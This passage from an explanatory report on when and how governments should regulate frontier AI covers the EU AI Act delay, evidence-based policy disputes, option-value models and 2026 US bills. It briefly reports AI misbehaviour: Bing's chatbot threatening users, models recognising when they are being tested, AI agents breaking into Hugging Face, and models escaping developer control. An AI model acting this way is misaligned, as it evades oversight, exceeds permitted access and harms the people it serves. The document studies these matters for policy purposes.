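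Their alternative is resilience, meaning preparations that limit harm whatever its source. Their 2026 Knight Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, suggests measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. The paper responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI's effect on jobs is slow. But Thompson thinks that AI is different because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect, and that this justifies exceptional measures.

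Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out such measures, but they want stronger reasons for a measure the more it acts on harm that has not happened, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than any human, and that defenders use these tools too. They also concede that schools, hospitals and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that the US government has done little to prepare. Resilience takes years of spending before an attack, so a country that relies on it instead of restricting AI still has to act early.

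### Did the EU's early law get stuck?

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can "prematurely freeze" business models and product categories. If a law labels all AI in hiring as high-risk, it may apply the same rules to software that rejects applicants and software that reads scanned text. The EU AI Act uses categories like these and was passed early, so it is a test of how hard such a law is to correct.

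The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities they would deal with. In November 2025 the European Commission warned that the delays could greatly increase costs and slow innovation, and proposed to start the duties only once standards or other support tools were available. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

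The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note from the law firm White & Case. That was six days before the old deadline and about eight months after the proposal. The amendment itself, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that compliance had become "heavier than expected". It narrows the definition of a safety component, which had risked labelling too many systems high-risk. Companies must now take steps to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they do. The EU also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

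The EU corrected its law fairly quickly, and in both directions, which counts against the fear that early rules cannot be changed. But postponing a duty before it applies is unusually easy. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent the money, and nobody yet had a strong interest in keeping the rules. An ineffective rule would be harder to remove after ten years, when consultants and compliance departments depended on it.

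The postponement better supports the complaint that legislators act before they know enough. The EU imposed duties before the standards for meeting them existed. As a result, most of the duties for high-risk AI systems in its 2024 law will not apply until more than three years after the law took effect.

### What counts as evidence, and who produces it?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. The group included Narayanan and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded the AI company World Labs. By July 2025 the group had grown to 20 and wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it.

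Bommasani and colleagues proposed that governments encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outsiders who disclose who paid them and how much access they had. They also proposed requiring large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. Under their proposals, governments would collect reports of harm after release, as the United States does for cyberattacks, and protect researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith, because companies' terms of service often forbid such testing. Where a danger exists even without AI, the group would strengthen defences elsewhere, for instance at companies that sell biological materials. It also suggested that governments decide in advance which evidence would lead to which response.

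Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had already answered the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy needs evidence but argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for more of it will neglect some risks. Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. After Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies even have a reason not to write dangers down, because a victim's lawyers could use the document in court.

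Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can readily train a language model to stop insulting an ethnic group, and can count how often it still does. Its subtler associations with that group are harder to detect, and they persist after the training.

AI companies also pay for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to companies that regulation could affect, and that the article did not disclose those ties. The group listed several such ties in 2025. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with those made by tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which also benefited from delay.

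There is good reason to think the evidence is skewed, but it is less clear in which direction. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence fit the complaint about disclosure. But focusing on what is easy to measure can also exaggerate a danger, as the written biology tests did. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect a bias towards alarm, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. These biases don't cancel out neatly, and a regulator would need better information to correct for them.

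### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, while process rules govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Regulators should know that an ingredient is harmful before they ban it, but they can require food labels without knowing which ingredients are harmful, and the labels may help researchers find out.

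Ignorance about AI's risks can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules immediately. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for such rules, none of which requires a government to decide in advance which AI risk is most serious.

| Type of goal | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that researches risks, evaluates systems and promotes good practice |
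| Documentation | Developers register frontier models and document nine things in all: the registration itself, basic facts, internal risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, compute and shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Authorities see the full documents and the public sees redacted ones; courts may compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors |
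| Other evidence | Labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents |

In a February 2025 comparison of governments, the EU fully met nine of the goals and partly met five. Britain, Canada and the United States each fully met only one, having a government institute, although American states have since passed laws on transparency.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, so a ban based on a compute threshold could stop harmless models and miss harmful ones. If a government uses the threshold only to decide who must register, the developer of a harmless model faces, at worst, some unnecessary paperwork.

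The two camps largely agree on process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and in 2026 they listed transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers as common ground. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. Amodei supported disclosure laws when he still thought it was too early for stricter ones. Casado agrees less, since he would leave the existing rules unchanged until the marginal risks are understood.

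The remaining dispute is mostly over when a government may stop someone from building or releasing a model. Amodei would give it that power now for his four dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor would first ask whether better defences could be enough, and they generally oppose limits on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues leave room to delay substantive rules but don't say how much evidence would end the delay. More data would narrow these differences, but people would still disagree about whether the developer or the regulator must prove their case.

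Process rules also burden companies. EU legislators weakened one such rule, a duty to train staff, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. A long list of required documents could produce the waste that Amodei describes, with teams filling in forms about minor risks. Casper and colleagues reply that such burdens are usually far lighter than those of substantive rules, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That answer is weaker for small companies, which have made fewer such promises.

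More seriously, a process rule does not by itself stop a dangerous release. Under a pure disclosure law, a developer could register a model, publish an assessment showing that it helps people make biological weapons, and then legally release its weights, just as a shop may sell food full of sugar as long as the label is accurate. Publicity or the fear of lawsuits might still deter the developer.

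## How can the cost of acting early be weighed against the cost of waiting?

A rule strict enough to stop a dangerous release will sometimes stop a harmless one. A government therefore has to compare what it loses by restricting AI needlessly with what it loses by restricting it too late. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, at first to decide when to develop natural land, and several have recently applied the same reasoning to AI.

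### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Anthony Fisher later restated the argument in its simplest form. In Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in the future, either developed or preserved, but the answer will be clear by the time of the later decision. Cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher by his own admission, had long replaced the uncertain future with its average and picked whichever option looked better. That method undervalues preservation,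 because an owner who preserves the land can still choose after learning more. The amount it leaves out is:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the future values of the land if preserved or developed, and E means the average over all possible futures. The first term is the average result for an owner who learns these values before picking the better option. The second is the average result for an owner who must pick now. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

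A forest example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows how this can reverse a decision. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if its ecology proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. To complete the example, suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Keeping it forever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it immediately looks better if those are the only two options. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, which is worth 230 on average. Waiting is therefore the best choice, and the option value is the 30 it gains over clearing immediately.

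The OECD points out that waiting gains nothing if it does not reduce uncertainty. This matters for AI because a government may learn little from a year of testing if the model recognises when it is being tested.

### Rules can be hard to undo as well

People on both sides of the AI dispute can use option value, which favours delaying a choice that cannot be reversed. It is a reason to hold back a model's weights, because nobody can undo their publication, and also a reason to delay a law that nobody will ever repeal.

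Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict in climate policy. A power company that must install equipment to clean its exhaust cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and a government that waits cannot restore the earlier climate, so there is also a reason to act early.

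Pindyck also calculated how long a government should wait in one simple case. Under the ordinary test, it should permanently cut emissions once the lasting damage from each unit exceeds the cost of cutting it. If the future damage is uncertain and the policy cannot be undone, the damage must reach γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on how the damage changes over time. With a discount rate of 4% and damage that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, γ is 2. The government should then wait until the damage is twice what the ordinary test requires, and longer if the damage is more uncertain.

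This result depends on damage that rises in proportion to pollution, with no point at which it suddenly becomes catastrophic. Pindyck also describes work by the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if a policy has no unrecoverable costs, but could be a reason to pollute either more or less if some costs are unrecoverable. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the difficulty of undoing a policy often matters more than the difficulty of undoing the damage, and re-examines that result for damage with a tipping point.

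Whether to regulate AI early depends on whether the rule or the harm would be harder to undo. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) assumes that governments seldom revise major environmental policies. The EU amended its AI Act fairly quickly, but nobody has found a comparable way to recall a model's weights once they are published.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up and do not estimate AI's real risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a kind of AI system is dangerous, and that it will do 100 units of damage if it is. A rule costs 5 units and, if adopted early, prevents 80% of the damage.

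With no rule at all, the expected cost is 10. If the government acts now, it pays 5 for certain and still faces a 10% chance of losing 20, so the expected cost is 7. If it waits until it learns the truth, it pays for the rule only if the danger is real. Let r be the share of the damage that a late rule still prevents. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.1 × (5 + 100 × (1 − r))

Waiting costs 2.5 if a late rule works as well as an early one (r = 0.8) and 10.5 if a late rule is useless. Waiting costs less than acting now when r is above 0.35, so a late rule can be the better choice even if it is less than half as effective as an early one.

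This assumes the early rule is permanent. If the government could repeal the rule once the danger proved imaginary, a needless rule might cost 2 in total instead of 5. Acting now would then cost 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 2, or 4.3, and waiting would cost less only if r were greater than 0.62. Making a rule easy to repeal therefore strengthens the case for adopting it early.

The probability of danger matters too, especially if the rule is permanent:

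| Probability of danger | Share a late rule must prevent for waiting to beat a permanent early rule | Share a late rule must prevent for waiting to beat a repealable early rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None, because the early rule costs more than it saves | More than 42% |
| 10% | More than 35% | More than 62% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 72% |
| 50% | More than 75% | More than 78% |

A permanent rule is better than no rule only if the probability of danger is above about 6%, but a repealable rule is better than none if the probability is above about 2.6%. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A government that makes its rules easy to repeal must still show that the probability is above a threshold, but that threshold is much lower.

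The value of r differs from one danger to another. It may be fairly high for a model that stays on its developer's servers, close to zero for published weights that help people make biological weapons, and somewhere in between for software flaws. A government could reasonably wait in one of these cases and act early in another.

Governments can also raise r in advance by hiring experts, arranging access to companies and preparing legal powers. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that building this capacity now makes sense for both optimists and pessimists. In the example, preparations that raised r from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the cost of waiting from 7.5 to 4.5, so they would be worth making at any cost up to 3.

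The example may overstate the case for waiting, because it assumes that the government learns the truth in time and then acts. Suppose the government has only an even chance of recognising a real danger before the damage is done. Waiting then beats the permanent early rule only if r is greater than 0.65, up from 0.35. A repealable rule also depends on learning, since someone must establish that the danger was imaginary before the government can safely repeal the rule.

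### When the rule does not reach everyone

Now suppose that the rule reaches only a share b of the danger, and that the rest comes from determined builders. An early rule then prevents 80% of that share instead of 80% of the whole, but costs just as much. The permanent rule has an expected cost of 15 − 8b, so it beats having no rule only if b is above about 0.63. The repealable rule has an expected cost of 12.3 − 8b, so it is worth having if b is above about 0.29. If half of the danger is out of reach, the permanent rule raises the expected cost from 10 to 11, while the repealable rule lowers it to 8.3.

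Evasion also makes waiting somewhat more attractive. Late bans are no easier to enforce than early ones, but an early rule has costs even if there is no danger. Suppose that early and late rules can both reach 80% of the danger, and that r is now the share of that 80% that a late rule prevents. Waiting is then better than the permanent early rule if r is above about 0.24, instead of 0.35. The determined-builder argument therefore gives governments a reason to delay a rule that is expensive and hard to repeal.

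The share b measures danger, not the number of companies, so it is close to zero if a single developer beyond the law's reach would cause the same catastrophe anyway. The example also assigns no value to delay, so a rule that postponed a catastrophe by five years would count as a complete failure. Models of races between rival builders treat delay differently.

### Learning by waiting

People usually learn about a technology gradually, and a government can allow some uses before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses.

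In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is a probability μ that a disaster will happen. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how advanced the technology has become, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back to the old one.

People learn simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, according to the equation:

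dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would fall to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should adopt the new technology when its immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

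αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The symbol α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage it would do there. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. The bracket on the right is a stuck sector's total loss over all future years, which is the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's own output.

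If no disaster comes, every sector eventually adopts the new technology, because μ falls and the technology's lead grows. The most dangerous sectors adopt it last. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a discount rate of 4%, damage of between one and five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

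A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential for damage also grows faster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a delay of a few years matters less in comparison. The effect appears mainly in the riskier sectors. By the condition above, the first sector should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. But Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster technology should spread faster if a disaster would do less damage than the technology produces in output.

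In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage it imposes on others would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of each sector. A single tax on all sectors could let the wrong ones adopt first. For example, social media companies might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until it has proven fairly safe would also be better than no regulation.

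The figures of 40 and 60 years show that a long delay can be justified, but they are a poor guide to how long AI adoption should take. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their model's inputs and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their model also concerns the use of AI across an economy, whereas a developer can lose control of an open-weight model as soon as it is published, before most sectors have used it.

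They also assume that one decision-maker controls the whole economy and has no rivals. A country that delayed while others went ahead might learn from their mistakes, but it would give up some growth and could still suffer AI-assisted cyberattacks from abroad.

### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) called "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The economist Joshua Gans changed this assumption and reached a different conclusion.

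In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, there are two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to use AI, from not at all (x = 0) to everywhere (x = 1). Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period is equal to x. If nobody finds any harm, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to:

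μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx)

Suppose μ starts at 20%. If society uses AI at half the possible scale and finds no harm, μ falls to about 11%. If it does not use AI at all, it learns nothing.

If people can stop using AI once they discover harm, the best choice is either full use or none. Full use is best when:

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

In this model, δ measures how much the second period counts compared with the first. The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but Gans's derivation gives a plus. Suppose the damage is five times the benefit and δ is 0.9. If society cannot learn from using AI, it should use it only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If it can learn, it should accept a probability of up to about 32%, because risking losses in the first period may show that AI is safe to use in the second.

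If people cannot stop using AI, the answer lies between these extremes. The chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to use AI. With the same numbers and a 15% probability of harm, society should use AI at about 73% of full scale in the first period, compared with full use if it could not learn. At 22%, it should use AI at about 44% of full scale, compared with no use if it could not learn.

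If tests can reveal AI's harms before anyone uses it, nobody needs to use it just to learn about them, and Gans agrees that this can favour delay. The choice between his model and that of Acemoglu and Lensman depends largely on the type of harm. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans thinks that people cannot easily assess misinformation, disruption to education or the replacement of workers without real use. Biological weapons are different because Hong and colleagues could study them in a laboratory, and nobody should wait for a real attack to find out whether AI helps attackers.

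Test awareness complicates this division because it makes laboratory results less informative, so real use may reveal more. But that favours widespread use only if society can survive what it discovers. Gans's model always includes a second period in which to apply the lesson, so it does not cover a catastrophe that leaves nobody to apply it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) proposed small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people could find harms while they could still limit the damage.

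His model also has a single decision-maker who chooses how widely everyone uses AI. A rival's widespread use would produce knowledge too, which might reduce a cautious country's need to experiment. But it could also expose the cautious country to harm it had chosen to avoid, and that country could not stop the rival by ending its own use.

### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns both from scaling up its technology and from the passage of time. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up, which can mean developing the technology further or deploying it more widely. It cannot reverse this decision later.

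The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and is more willing to take risks than society would like. It may keep a large share of any gains or bear only a small share of any harm. The regulator could respond with a tax, a fixed limit or something more complicated, but the effect of a tax depends on what the company knows and wants, which the regulator does not know exactly.

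Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator revises as it learns more. If ℓ is the scale the company chooses in period t and L is the cap for that period, the penalty is:

0 if ℓ ≤ L, and infinite if ℓ > L

The regulator sets each cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself and had only its own information. For example, it might let a company double the computing power behind its models this year, then, if tests are reassuring, allow two more doublings next year, and otherwise allow none.

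A policy's guarantee is the expected benefit to society in the worst case, across every way the company might learn and every motive the model allows. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. If the company scales up to the cap, society gets the result the regulator planned. If the company stops earlier, it has usually learned something discouraging or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Since the company takes more risks than society would like, a risk that worries the company should worry society too.

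Other policies may offer the same guarantee, but a regulator might later want to abandon them. A company that expected this could change its behaviour to influence the new policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and never gives a regulator a reason to abandon it. The same result holds if slowing down also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

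This is a strong argument for conditional triggers, but not for strict limits today. Conditional triggers are duties written in advance that take effect when a stated test result or event occurs. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments seemed premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They leave open whether governments need to act yet.

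The guarantee protects the regulator from what it doesn't know about the company, but not from its own mistakes. To set the cap, the regulator still needs a starting estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much that harm would matter. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify such an estimate for extinction. The regulator must also measure scale, and training compute alone is no longer a reliable measure.

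The infinite penalty stands for perfect enforcement against a single company, and Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that monitoring and enforcement remain open problems. A developer abroad or in hiding would face no penalty. If that developer scaled up past the cap, the regulated company's restraint could still give society time to learn, but society could no longer use that knowledge to stop the technology.

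## Does evidence of danger make governments act in time?

An adaptive speed limit needs a regulator with the legal power to set one. People who want more evidence before creating that power usually assume legislators will act soon after the evidence appears. The United States is a good test of this assumption because many leading developers are based there and evidence of danger built up quickly in 2026. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

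### Transparency first, binding rules later

So far, American laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models have come from the states. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York adopted its RAISE Act the same year. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These measures mostly require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Federal bills have since copied those figures.

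Anthropic helped pass all three laws, and Amodei explained the strategy behind them in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. The strategy was to require disclosure so that outsiders could see risks as they emerged, and legislators could then use that evidence to write binding rules for the worst of them. Amodei described disclosure laws, along with export controls on chips, as ways to keep options open and prepare to react quickly later.

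The strategy depends on the second stage being fast. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, a reply to an essay Amodei published in January 2026, argued that it would be too slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so even light rules took almost three years. Amodei thought extremely powerful AI might be only one or two years away. If he was right, legislators would have to pass much stricter rules in a fraction of the time.

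Counting from the release of ChatGPT somewhat exaggerates the delay, since nobody was trying to pass SB 53 for most of that time. California passed it about a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But even a year is as long as Amodei's shorter forecast, and Congress is usually slower than a single state. By June Amodei had moved on to the second stage himself, asking for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration.

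### From Mythos Preview to the midterms

At the start of 2026 the White House opposed even disclosure laws. A Republican legislator in Utah had proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a state House committee passed the bill without dissent, but the White House wrote on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the administration had also tried and failed twice in 2025 to have Congress override state AI laws.

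In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, says that what senior officials said and did changed remarkably afterwards. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the president's circle was divided, with the former AI adviser David Sacks wanting little or no regulation and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanting stricter controls on models like Mythos. The White House withdrew a draft executive order at the last minute in May, then issued one in June. It called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber abilities before release. The review, still voluntary, followed in August, about four months after the Mythos announcement.

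The government acted much faster when it used a power it already had. On 12 June, it used export control law to make Anthropic halt access to two of its models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. An administration can therefore stop a model without waiting for Congress. The episode also helps explain why AI companies fear such powers, because the same administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes.

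Legislators introduced two bipartisan bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create federal oversight of frontier developers. It grew out of a draft from June, so the break-in did not prompt it.

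Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a rival bill that would require the Department of Energy to start testing advanced models within 90 days of enactment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text published by Congress.wiki gives the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, after which Congress would have to legislate again. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing another rival bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report carried by Newsquawk (2026).

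House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House left for a six-week recess without acting.

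Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that break-ins by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the two parties now cooperate on large laws mostly after crises, such as the COVID pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. If that pattern holds for AI, Congress would be more likely to act after large damage than after test results or minor incidents.

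The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need the support of at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

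House Republicans still hope that an AI bill from the summer will pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original version would override the three state laws. Her outline of 19 November would instead create "a federal floor" and leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

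This dispute over state laws has little to do with how dangerous AI is. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced the costly patchwork of state rules. Many Democrats refuse to give up those rules. Another alarming test result might make both sides more anxious to pass a law, but it would not settle whether California or Congress should regulate AI.

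### How much proof would the bills demand?

A law passed in time can still fail to prevent damage if it requires proof that nobody can supply before the damage occurs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

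The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed evaluator, who would report at least every six months. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. To act beyond that period, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but in most cases a court could not intervene until the final order.

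The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the damage may be some way off. A model that could already help a novice make a weapon might qualify even if nobody was planning an attack. However, the word "imminent" suggests that disaster must be days away, and the definition leaves room for a judge to read it more strictly.

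Anthropic's proposals changed over the year. In its June framework, the company asked Congress to create legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026), and Amodei wrote of blocking models with "unacceptable risks". On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would now have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares this draft with the FRONTIER Act.

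| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Danger required | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale |
| Role of the court | Reviews a final order already in force, and overturns it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question afresh before the model stops |
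| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Later changes | The department writes and updates regulations | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Suppose a test shows on Monday that an unreleased model can help beginners make a virus, and the developer plans to publish the weights on Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop publication on Tuesday after a preliminary decision. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have until Friday to assemble a case and persuade a judge. This is possible, since courts sometimes grant emergency orders within days. But the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would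 have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows how hard such a case could be to win. A developer's lawyers would cite its finding of no significant benefit, and a careful judge might ask for another study. If the developer published the weights in the meantime, better evidence would come too late to keep them private. The judge would then face the same evidence dilemma that Congress had meant to settle by passing the law.

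A serious argument for involving a judge is that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse shutdown powers. Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but in a comment quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he writes that limiting those powers might make sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The draft also has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security and on evaluators' access to information.

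Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". Officials could meet that standard with test results alone, before a disaster was close. If the revised bill adopts that standard, the remaining objection will be about how quickly a court can decide.

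### Triggers, sunset clauses and standby powers

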